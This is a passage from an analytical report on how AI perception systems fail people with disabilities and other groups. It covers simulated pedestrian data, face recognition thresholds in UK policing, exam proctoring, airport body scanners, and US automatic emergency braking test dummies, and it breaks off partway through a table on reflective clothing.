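X-World attempts to fill the gap with simulation. Zhang and colleagues added 28 models of wheelchairs and canes to the Carla driving simulator and attached them to its existing adult and child pedestrians. They set the figures' gaits by hand and gave the cane users realistic techniques, such as tapping or sweeping the cane from side to side. They then recorded 40 hours of travel through five towns in varied light and weather, using four cameras around a car and, for a view from the sidewalk, two on pedestrians of different heights. The resulting 72,000 images contain 224,951 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 use wheelchairs and 25,575 use canes.

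The task was instance segmentation, in which a model marks the exact pixels belonging to each person or object. Zhang and colleagues took a standard model trained on either general photographs or real street scenes, then trained it further on simulated images. The table shows average precision on simulated test images.

| Training images | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
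| General photos | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| General photos and simulation | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Street scenes | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| Street scenes and simulation | 63.0 | 31.5 | 48.0 |

Simulated examples more than tripled the score for wheelchair users, but other pedestrians gained even more points, so the gap between the two groups widened. A model loses points if it finds a wheelchair user but includes the chair in the person's outline, so the score of 1.2 does not mean that the model overlooked nearly everyone in a wheelchair, although a score this low is a bad sign.

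In a further experiment, the model had to recognize wheelchairs and canes as separate objects. It scored 33.2 on wheelchairs in towns it had not seen, but 20.9 when the wheelchair designs were also new. Its score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0 to 26.0. New weather made little difference. Canes scored below 1 in every test, despite thousands of examples, while the people holding them scored above 50. A car using this model would probably detect a blind pedestrian but miss the cane, the best visual clue that the person can't see the car.

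The main doubt is whether any of this carries over to real streets. For a real-world test, Zhang and colleagues took 383 images from public videos, mostly on YouTube, showing 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users. These are the results for the model that started from general photos:

| Added training images | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
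| Simulated only | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| Real only | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| Simulated and real | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

The first row comes from a simpler test without separate categories for mobility aids, so only the other three are directly comparable. The model trained only on simulated images did very poorly on real ones, scoring just 9.2 even for ordinary pedestrians. Adding simulated images to real ones raised the score for wheelchair users by 2.1 points, or by 0.6 for the model that started from street scenes. The test set included so few wheelchair users that gains of this size could be due to chance. A few hundred real images helped far more than tens of thousands of simulated ones, though Zhang and colleagues see the results as support for the simulation. Rendering and detectors have both improved since 2021, so a repeat of the study might well find that simulated images improve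 detection in real ones more.

*WheelPose*, a 2024 study by William Huang and colleagues, applied the same idea to pose estimation, the task of locating a person's joints in an image. Existing models do this poorly for wheelchair users, who are rare in the training data. The team generated images of wheelchair users in a game engine, partly from motion-capture recordings. Models with extra training on these images became better at finding wheelchair users and their joints. If a team running an audit like the one by Khoshkdahan and colleagues used an ordinary pose model to label posture automatically, the labels would be least reliable for the people about whom the least is known.

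### Predicting unusual movement

A car that has detected a person still has to predict where that person will go. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard datasets for path prediction also lack people with disabilities. Their example is a blind pedestrian who takes longer at a crossing to explore it by touch. A predictor trained only on sighted people could predict that this pedestrian will clear the lane sooner than they do.

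The error is larger for someone like Adam, who rolls his wheelchair backward. If he enters the road at 1.5 meters per second and the software forecasts the same speed in the direction he is facing, the forecast is wrong by 3 meters after one second, about the width of a traffic lane, and by 6 meters after two. X-World's simulated people would not have exposed this error, because Zhang and colleagues tuned their movements to match common techniques. The team also tested only how well a model outlines people, not how well it forecasts their paths.

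The only evidence of such a failure in vehicle software is Jutta Treviranus's informal test with footage of a friend who travels backward, and her accounts of it differ. When she described the friend, Adam, in print in 2017, she predicted that machines would probably misunderstand him and did not mention having tested any. In *We Count*, a talk she gave to web developers during the COVID-19 pandemic, she dates the test to 2015 and refers to the friend as a woman.

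Moura relies on a blog post that Treviranus published in 2018 and calls the story "anecdotal evidence". He describes one model rather than several and adds that it failed to recognize the friend as a person. An article in Nonprofit Quarterly quotes him and generalizes that a car's sensors register people only if they move in an expected way. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) states that "studies have revealed" that vehicle control systems often struggle to recognize wheelchair users. Its source is the 2019 report by Whittaker and colleagues, which recounts the same informal test.

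The account is a first-person report of an unpublished test, so no one else can check how many times Treviranus ran the models or what they did when a wheelchair user rolled forward. Treviranus and Moura also describe the failure differently. Treviranus blames the forecast, whereas Moura says the model did not recognize a person at all. Better images of wheelchairs could fix a recognition failure but might not fix a wrong forecast. A published repeat would need footage of the same person moving forward and backward at the same speed, and a record of the model's detections and forecasts.

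### Are disabled people too varied to average?

Treviranus uses the test to make a broader argument that does not depend on it. In her talk, she describes an imaginary plot of everyone's needs, in which about 80% of the points crowd into the middle 20% of the space and the other 20% are scattered over the rest. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Predictions work well in the middle because each person there has many close neighbors in the data. They fail at the edge, where people differ from the majority and from one another.

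She then argues that the usual fairness audit can't detect this kind of failure, because it compares a clearly defined group with everyone else. Disabled people, she says, share no trait that would mark them out in the data, only their distance from the average. Whittaker and colleagues (2019), in a report for the AI Now Institute, make the related point that people with the "same" disability can have very different lives, depending on their race, class and gender. *Outlier bias*, a conference abstract about AI and curb ramps, treats these failures as a separate kind of bias because they follow no pattern across a group, whereas bias usually means a systematic error.

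An average can hide such failures. Suppose that in a group of 100 wheelchair users, 95 move in common ways and five don't. If a detector misses 2% of the 95 and 80% of the five, its miss rate for the whole group is 5.9%. If it also misses 5.9% of everyone else, the equal opportunity difference is zero, and an audit using that measure would not detect the problem. Splitting the group further soon leaves too few people to test. To be 95% confident that a subgroup's miss rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 people from it with no misses, and there may not be 59 people in a city who move as Adam does.

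A good average for a group isn't enough to call a system safe for each of its members. Group averages are still useful, though. X-World compared the averages for wheelchair users and other pedestrians and found a large gap.

*Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how much people who use the same mobility aid differ. In the study, 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters, or manual or motorized wheelchairs looked at the same 50 photographs of sidewalks and answered yes, no or unsure when asked if they could get past the barrier in each. At least 80% of an aid's users gave the same answer about a photograph in only 36 of the 260 pairings of photograph and aid. Among cane users, a person's general tendency to say yes or no explained 27% of the variation in the answers, and the photograph explained 14%.

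Maia and colleagues also tried to predict each person's answers to new photographs. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the three answers:

$$B = \sum_{c} (q_c - y_c)^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the predicted probability of answer $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model given only the photograph and the type of aid scored 0.550. When it was also given eight of the person's answers to other photographs, it scored 0.479. This was better than a prediction based on how other users of the same aid had answered the same photograph, which scored 0.514. Adding the person's own answers helped most for people whose answers were furthest from the rest of their group, as Treviranus would expect.

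Other results in the study fit her argument less well. Most of the improvement, 0.057 of 0.071, came from a single number for how strict each person was. People who differ mainly in strictness vary in one way rather than in many, and some of the difference may be caution in answering a survey rather than ability. A model built from one person's eight answers alone did no better than the model given only the aid and the photograph. The method worked because it started from the group and adjusted for the individual. For users of motorized wheelchairs and scooters, the photograph mattered more than the person.

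The study also asked people to judge from photographs what they could pass, and did not test whether a car would detect them. Its results are still relevant to path prediction, because someone who can't get past a broken slab may turn back or go around it in the road. The disagreement suggests that the type of aid is a poor guide to which of these a person will do. A predictor that treated all manual wheelchair users alike would often be wrong.

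### Can simulation and worst-case tests cover rare people?

A developer could reply that safety testing doesn't need a statistical group. An ordinary test reports the average failure rate $r$ over a sample of $n$ cases, while a worst-case test looks for the highest failure rate in a set of possible cases $X$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i) \quad\text{versus}\quad \max_{x \in X} r(x)$$

Only one person in a city may roll backward into intersections, but a simulator can simulate that person 10,000 times, at different speeds and in different light, without endangering anyone. The result of a worst-case test would depend on the five people in 100 whom an average hides.

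This reply is largely right, and Treviranus's proposals are consistent with it. In 2017 she announced a "race to the edge", in which universities would write secret tests of unusual scenarios and publish each machine learning system's results. She later described an early experiment that removes the most typical examples from the training data, so that a model has to learn from the less typical ones. In her talk she says such systems adapt better to change, but gives no figures.

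The reply is strongest for movement. A planner receives only a position and a speed, so a simulated wheelchair does not have to look real to test whether the planner can handle one that reverses into the road. A planner could also do without a forecast by assuming that anyone nearby might move in any direction, but if it did this everywhere, the car would drive very slowly through any busy street. At the braking rate used earlier, a car traveling at 40 km/h takes about 2.4 seconds to stop, and someone moving at 2 meters per second covers 4.8 meters in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for almost everyone on the nearest sidewalk.

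The reply is weaker for detection. X-World's results on real images mean that passing a simulated test is poor evidence that a system will detect people reliably on the road. The set $X$ also contains only what the testers thought to include. X-World has no walkers or scooters, and its model did much worse on wheelchair designs that were not in its training data. Testers may not think of some people. When Ibrahimi and colleagues tracked the gaze of 1,272 people looking at scenes about automated vehicles, the participants paid less attention to people with reduced mobility than to other groups, even though most endorsed fairness and diversity as values. Physical tests can't yet fill the gap because standard test tracks have no wheelchair dummy.

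Moura wants rules to stop developers from using synthetic data as a substitute for better data on disabled people, and the X-World results support his position. He also warns that collecting more real data has drawbacks for disabled people, who already face more surveillance than most and are easier to identify in supposedly anonymous records. For example, a person who travels backward through a city in a wheelchair is recognizable even with his face blurred. But the real images that helped in X-World numbered only in the hundreds, so a developer could start with a small set filmed with the consent of the people in it.

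## Face recognition, exam proctoring and body scanners: when the error is a false alarm

Misses are the main danger in driving. Systems that search for suspects, cheating students or hidden weapons can also harm people by wrongly flagging them, which may lead to an arrest, an accusation or a body search.

### One threshold, unequal false matches

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and gives any two faces a similarity score $s$. If the score reaches the confidence threshold $t$, the system reports a possible match. For a group $g$, the two kinds of error are:

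$$\text{miss}_g(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{same person}, g)$$

$$\text{false match}_g(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{different people}, g)$$

Raising the threshold $t$ can only increase misses and reduce false matches, and lowering it does the reverse. If pairs of strangers from one group typically score higher than pairs from another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group. This can happen when a model trains on few faces from a group and learns little about how to tell them apart.

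For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs, using the same threshold for every demographic group within each algorithm. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Many algorithms from American developers produced far more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but algorithms from China did not, which suggests that training data matters. A few of the most accurate algorithms had almost no gap between groups.

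Those algorithms are now old, but recent British tests have found the same pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that British police use to compare a suspect's picture with custody photographs. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, recruited 401 people and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. Some searches included the person's own photograph in the database. The others left it out, so any match they produced was false. All figures are percentages of searches.

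| Threshold | Missed, everyone | Missed, Black men | False alarm, everyone | False alarm, white women | False alarm, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 32.6 | 14.9 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white people of both sexes, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false alarms, but misses were most common for Black people. In principle, police could set a separate threshold for each group. Searches for Black women would need one between 0.85 and 0.9 to match the 0.1% false alarm rate that white women have at 0.8. But an operator would have to guess the race and sex of a stranger in a blurry picture before every search.

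The software is also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec says later versions are much less biased.

### Who gets the false match

In a search of this kind, a false match harms someone in the database who resembles the suspect. The table lists rates by the group of the person in the submitted picture, but most wrong candidates belong to the same group.

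The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would be 27% of these candidates but about 7% of the people searched for, and Black women would be 9% of the candidates but about 1% of the people searched for. White men would be 29% of the candidates and 69% of the people searched for. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the total number of false matches in each group, but the algorithm still gives some groups a far larger share of false matches than their share of searches. The test database held equal numbers of each group, so the imbalance in real searches could be smaller.

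Real searches also cover many more faces than the test did. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make around 25,000 searches a month of some 19 million custody images, about 105 times as many images as in the test. A larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike, and as long as false alarms are rare, they increase roughly in proportion to its size. The 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would therefore become about 20%. This is a rough estimate, because the real database has a different mix of people and the pictures police submit are often worse than those in the test.

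### Why police went back to the lower threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing leads. The chiefs reversed the order the next month, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

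The number of useful leads the forces lost is unclear, since some of the missing matches were correct and others false. In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. The loss in practice was probably larger, because security camera pictures are often poorer and correct matches from them would score lower. A force could find out by tracing what became of the leads it received at each setting.

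The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office says the setting in use finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false alarm gaps are wide.

Police defend their use of face recognition by pointing to human review. Trained operators look at every candidate match, an investigating officer checks again, and a match does not count as evidence. A police spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz was "confident these safeguards protect the public from the identified bias".

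The safeguards did not protect Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer whose case Wilding (2026) describes in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Officers arrested him in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited, and he spent 10 hours in a cell. When he asked his interviewers whether the suspect looked like him, they laughed at how different the two looked. Thames Valley Police later wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly suspected him in 2021 and released him without charge. In a separate case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had arrested after he came 32nd on a list of possible matches.

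These cases show that review can fail, but not how often it does. They also suggest that a false match can influence the officers who are supposed to check it. The victims are not always from the groups with the highest error rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a white grandmother in Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match.

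Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better algorithm can reduce both. The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's different scale. Outside that range, gaps between groups returned. At 7727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. The test used the same 401 people and mostly good photographs, so the error-free range may be narrower, or may vanish, when police use worse pictures to search 19 million images.

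### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares passersby with a watchlist, and a false alarm harms the passerby, whom an officer may stop. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used a watchlist of 180,000 faces and video of the same 401 volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each.

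At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognized 89.3% of volunteers who were on the watchlist and wrongly flagged 0.17% of passes by volunteers who were not. At 50, it recognized 91.7% and wrongly flagged 0.52%. The false alarm rate at 50 was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers.

The laboratory judged the software equitable at a setting of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only three people had false alarms at that setting, with seven false alarms between them. The published rates imply that one Black woman had five of the seven, on about half of her walks. When one person in a group of 60 has false alarms, the true share of people affected could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%, so the test could not have ruled out a serious gap between groups. Her result also suggests that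 false alarms, like a detector's misses, can recur for the same person, so someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may be stopped repeatedly.

At a threshold of 50, whether the system passes depends on the size of the watchlist. British police guidance suggests a false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, and the laboratory calls the system not equitable. With 1,800 faces, the rate is about 1 in 3,700 and the same software passes at the same threshold, although the ratio between groups has not changed. Science & Technology in Policing's official summary, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists all three thresholds tested but gives results only for 55 and 63.

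False alarms are much rarer in actual use. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 in 2024–25, and that 10 of the 2,077 alerts were false. That system comes from another company, NEC. Its threshold may leave only a slim margin, because an earlier test found significantly more false alarms for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

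The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all police forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from who is on the watchlist. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026) promises legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

### Exam proctoring

Proctoring software monitors students through their webcams during an online exam. It typically checks for a missing face, a second person, unusual head or eye movement, or voices, and flags recordings for an instructor to review. Failing to detect a face can therefore cause a false alarm. For example, if the software doesn't detect the face of a student with dark skin in poor light, it may report that the student has left the room.

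*Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) compared a proctoring program's ratings of 357 students in four university courses. The program flagged Black students and students with darker skin for review significantly more often. Men and women did not differ significantly overall, so an audit by sex alone would have missed that women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex.

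The study uses data from real exams, so it is more realistic than a laboratory test, but nobody can know for certain which students cheated. Interpreting the gap as bias means assuming that the groups cheated about equally often. That assumption is reasonable, and a large gap for one combination of skin tone and sex would be hard to explain otherwise. But the result comes from one program at one university, and the darkest-skinned women were a small part of the sample.

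In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring Using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) tested the software on 30 computer science students. They told six to cheat and five others to act nervous but answer honestly. The software flagged none of the cheaters. Six is a small number, and these students knew more about computers than most, but the result undermines the usual justification for false alarms, that catching cheaters requires accepting some of them.

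For students whose disability affects gaze or movement, the evidence consists mainly of complaints and reasoning from how the software works. In *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students*, Lydia X. Z. Brown (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2020) argued that proctoring software can treat disabled students' ordinary behavior as suspicious. A student with nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily, can't keep a steady gaze. A student with tics may keep turning away from the camera, and the software may mistake a blind student's screen reader for another person's voice. The risk is plausible, but there seems to be no published comparison of flag rates between disabled and other students.

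Researchers could make such a comparison fairly cheaply by paying disabled and nondisabled volunteers to take a mock exam honestly, so that every flag would be a false alarm. Universities can switch off gaze checks for a student who asks, but the student must disclose a disability in advance to avoid an accusation.

### Airport body scanners

The scanners at American airports send out millimeter waves, which pass through clothing and reflect off the skin. Software compares the reflections with those expected from a human body and marks any unexpected area on a generic outline, and an officer then searches that area. For years, an officer had to press a button for male or female before each scan, and the software used a different expected shape for each. A transgender woman could set off an alarm at the groin if the officer chose female, or at the chest if the officer chose male. The Transportation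 Security Administration (TSA) announced in 2022 that it would replace this software with a version that does not need the button.

Thick or braided hair, turbans, wigs and prostheses can also depart from the expected outline. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, noted in *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) that headgear and body mass index can affect the false alarm rate. Its later audit, *Aviation Security* (2022), found that the TSA knew its screening could affect some groups more than others but had not collected the data needed to learn how often. The office had to rely on interviews and about 3,700 discrimination complaints from between October 2017 and March 2022. Complaints can reveal a problem, but calculating a false alarm rate for each group requires counts of all the passengers scanned and searched in that group.

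Body scanners require passengers to stand still with their arms raised. Those who cannot, including many wheelchair users, go through another form of screening that usually involves a pat-down, so they would be absent from any false alarm rate calculated from the machine's records.

### Who pays for each error

Each of these systems has some setting that trades misses for false alarms, but different people bear the two errors.

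| System | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Police photo search | Victims and the public | A lookalike in the database |
| Face recognition gate | The traveler it refuses | The person whose passport a stranger uses |
| Exam proctoring | Students who did not cheat | The student under suspicion |
| Body scanner | Everyone on the flight | The passenger who is searched |
| Pedestrian detection | The pedestrian | People in the car and behind it |

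Lowering the threshold shifts risk from some people to others in each of these systems, but the effect on an unusual person varies. In pedestrian detection, it helps that person and causes some needless braking for others. In a police face search, it helps victims of crime but puts more innocent people under suspicion, especially in groups whose faces the software distinguishes poorly. Whether the gain justifies the burden is a moral question, but the people who choose the threshold in policing are rarely the ones falsely matched.

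### Images collected for fairness audits

*Fair Human-Centric Image Dataset for Ethical AI Benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025) describes FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 images that Sony AI released in 2025. Sony AI recruited people for the dataset, whereas most of the pedestrian audits added labels to old street images. The 1,981 participants come from 81 countries and territories. They gave consent, received payment and can withdraw their pictures. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the images are also labeled for hairstyle, lighting, pose and other features that might explain an error.

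Auditors can use these labels to find gaps in accuracy and look for their causes. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced part of the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. A team could respond by training on more hairstyles, whereas just adding pictures of women might not help. Xiang and colleagues also found that a model that answers questions about images sometimes produced demeaning stereotypes, even when the questions were neutral.

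The British laboratory's volunteers also gave consent and stated their own ethnicity, and some were as young as 12. But the other 180,000 faces in the test came from police custody photographs. The testers broke down the results only by ethnicity, sex and age.

FHIBE excludes children, and its still pictures can't capture an unusual way of moving. Its size also limits what researchers can learn from it about rare groups. If one person in 500 uses a wheelchair, as assumed earlier, a random sample of this size would include about four wheelchair users.

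## Track tests: whom the dummies represent

Track tests examine pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance system that brakes by itself when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A laboratory drives a car toward a dummy on a closed road and records whether the car hits it, something an image audit cannot show.

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA had to respond to more than 1,000 public comments, so its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains at length whom its dummies represent and why it rejected requests for others.

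The dummy rides on a moving platform. A test begins when the car is four seconds away, at the distance

$$L_0 = 4.0 \times (v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{dummy}})$$

where $v_{\text{dummy}}$ is the dummy's speed in the car's direction of travel, which is zero if it is crossing. For a car at 60 km/h and a crossing dummy, the distance is 67 meters. From there, the test driver keeps the car within 1.6 km/h of the set speed, releases the accelerator once the car warns or brakes, and never touches the brake pedal. Any contact with the dummy is a failure, and the carmaker gets no second try.

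| Dummy | What it does | Where the car would hit it | Car speed (km/h) | Dummy speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Crosses from the right | A quarter of the way across the front | 10–60 | 5 | Day |
| Man | Crosses from the right | Middle | 10–60 | 5 | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Man | Crosses from the left | Middle | 10–60 | 8 | Day |
| Child | Comes out from behind parked cars | Middle | 10–50 | 5 | Day |
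| Man | Stands still, facing away | A quarter of the way across | 10–55 | 0 | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Man | Walks ahead of the car | A quarter of the way across | 10–65 | 5 | Day, low beams, high beams |

The system has to detect the dummy and predict its movement. NHTSA calculates that a car braking hard from 60 km/h must start braking about 20 meters, or 1.2 seconds, before the point of impact. A dummy walking at 5 km/h is then still 1.7 meters from that point. In the first test in the table, this puts the dummy more than a meter outside the path of a 1.8-meter-wide car.

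### Why carmakers design for the test

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA expects every car to pass if the agency tests it. Carmakers also have a commercial reason to do well in tests because they covet five-star safety ratings, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). The article reports that the agency put off adding pedestrian braking to its ratings until the 2027 model year.

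In the 2018 model year, NHTSA began rating cars on automatic braking for vehicles ahead, but with ratings alone, only about 65% of new vehicles came to meet the tests. The agency doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because it protects people outside the car, who have no say in the purchase. Buyers have little reason to pay for that protection.

Pedestrian braking has improved a great deal. Cars avoided the dummy in 60% of the motoring club AAA's nighttime tests in 2025, up from zero in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

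### The average man and the child

One dummy represents a man of average size and the other a child of six or seven. NHTSA took their dimensions from ISO 19206-2:2018, an international standard for pedestrian test targets. Their arms stay in a fixed pose while their legs swing in time with their forward motion. Moving legs shift the frequency of a radar echo differently than the torso does, and radar software can use this pattern to recognize someone walking. The head has a printed hairline but no face. Both dummies wear a long-sleeved black shirt, blue pants and black shoes.

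A wheelchair user has a lower, wider outline, often with a metal frame, and their legs do not make a walking motion. Passing the tests with these two dummies is therefore little evidence of whether a car would brake for a wheelchair user. FMVSS 127 more broadly requires cars to react to an imminent crash with a pedestrian, which presumably includes people in wheelchairs, but the agency's tests do not check whether cars meet that requirement for wheelchair users.

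The rule also requires a moving dummy to face the direction in which it moves. Adam pushes his wheelchair backward, so he faces away from where he is going. Since a car often has to start braking before a pedestrian reaches its path, software that predicts direction from the way a person faces could pass every test and still brake too late for him.

AARP, which represents older Americans, asked whether a walking speed of 5 km/h was low enough to protect people who walk more slowly. NHTSA replied that its speeds are "representative of able-bodied adults walking and running", and that slower people are easier to avoid because the car has longer to react. NHTSA is right about people who move steadily. When braking had to begin, a person walking at 2 km/h would be only about 0.2 meters outside the car's path, compared with more than a meter at 5 km/h. But the argument does not apply to a person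 who stops and starts, or whose walking frame hides their legs. A slower test would at least need no new equipment, because the adult dummy described in MESSRING's datasheet, *Euro NCAP Pedestrian Targets* (2024), can already move at 3 km/h.

### Requests for other dummies

The American Foundation for the Blind asked for the most inclusive dummies possible, including women and short adults. Other commenters wanted dummies with wheelchairs, walkers, scooters or canes. NHTSA expressed interest but said dummies with mobility aids needed more development, research and testing. It promised to monitor their progress "for possible inclusion in the standard at a future date".

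The agency had a good legal reason to be cautious. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and objective, and a carmaker that fails a test must be able to reproduce the result. Unless laboratories agree on the shape and radar echo of a wheelchair dummy, the same car might pass at one laboratory and fail at another.

That justifies leaving the dummy out in 2024, but not waiting for someone else to develop it. NHTSA began its own research on pedestrian braking, including work on dummies, in 2011 and gave most carmakers until 2029 to comply. At that pace, a wheelchair dummy begun in 2026 would not affect new cars until about 2044. The technical problem also looks manageable, because ISO has had a standard for cyclist dummies since 2020, and those too combine a person with a wheeled frame.

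The way NHTSA chose its scenarios also favors typical pedestrians. It declined to test turning cars, which account for about 48% of pedestrian crashes but only 5% of pedestrian deaths, and said its scenarios cover 90% of fatal crashes. People with mobility aids may be a small share of the deaths in every scenario. If so, ranking scenarios by deaths would never lead NHTSA to include them in its tests. Still, NHTSA doesn't require a danger to be common. Carmakers asked it to drop the test with a motionless pedestrian at night, a situation to which their own analysis attributed 479 deaths over eight years, and the agency kept the test.

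Several commenters, including AARP and Consumer Reports, asked NHTSA to add an adult female dummy and to use the child dummy in every test. NHTSA knew of no specification for a dummy representing a 5th-percentile woman (smaller than about 95% of women) and no ratings program that used one. It considered the adult male and child dummies reasonably representative of the pedestrians in crashes. A small woman's height falls between theirs, so a system that brakes for both dummies should usually brake for her.

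But this holds only where the agency tests both dummies. The child dummy appears in only one of the table's 12 combinations of scenario and light, and that test is in daylight. Every nighttime test uses the dummy of an average man. NHTSA left out a nighttime version of the child test because children rarely run out from behind parked cars in the dark. That is a fair reason to omit that scenario, but it doesn't explain why no nighttime test has a child dummy standing or walking in the road. The detectors that Li and colleagues audited missed most of the few children in their night images.

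In defending its choice, NHTSA cited a comment from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, that the evidence does not show that current systems are tuned only to the adult male dummy. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. Real pedestrians vary in size, so the systems clearly recognize more than one body size. They could still work best for people who resemble the dummy, which an overall crash reduction would not reveal.

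### A range of skin colors, one set of clothes

The standard for pedestrian dummies doesn't specify a skin color, so NHTSA uses the range in the standard for cyclist dummies, which runs from very dark to very light. The color applies to the face, neck and hands. Because NHTSA can test with any color in the range, a carmaker that wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for all of them.

NHTSA made this choice without evidence that existing systems miss people with dark skin, and noted that commenters had supplied none. Yet it treated a similar lack of evidence as a reason not to add a smaller adult dummy. The most likely explanation is that a color specification already existed and cost almost nothing to adopt.

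Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, objected to testing only with dummies in a black shirt and blue pants. NHTSA answered that it did not know enough to specify other clothing objectively, but encouraged carmakers to design for all kinds of clothing.

### Reflective clothing

Eight months after NHTSA issued the rule, IIHS published an experiment on this point. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 small SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h at night toward an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy crossed from either side, timed so that a car that didn't brake would hit it a quarter of the way across the car's front.

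Kidd and Spivey dressed the dummy in four outfits: plain black, black with a reflective running jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, and white. Strips at the joints help human drivers because they show how a body is moving. The crosswalk was either unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. The cars used low beams, except in a few runs that paired high beams with the black outfit.

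In 167 runs, the cars hit the dummy 99 times. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. These rates do not isolate the effect of clothing, since they include runs on an unlit road where the Honda did not slow even for plain black. Comparing outfits under the same lighting is more informative. With street lighting, the Honda slowed for the dummy in plain black or white but never for the jacket or the strips. The table shows the Mazda's average speed reduction, in percent, with low beams.

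| Outfit | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Black with reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | About 34 | About 34 | About 34 |

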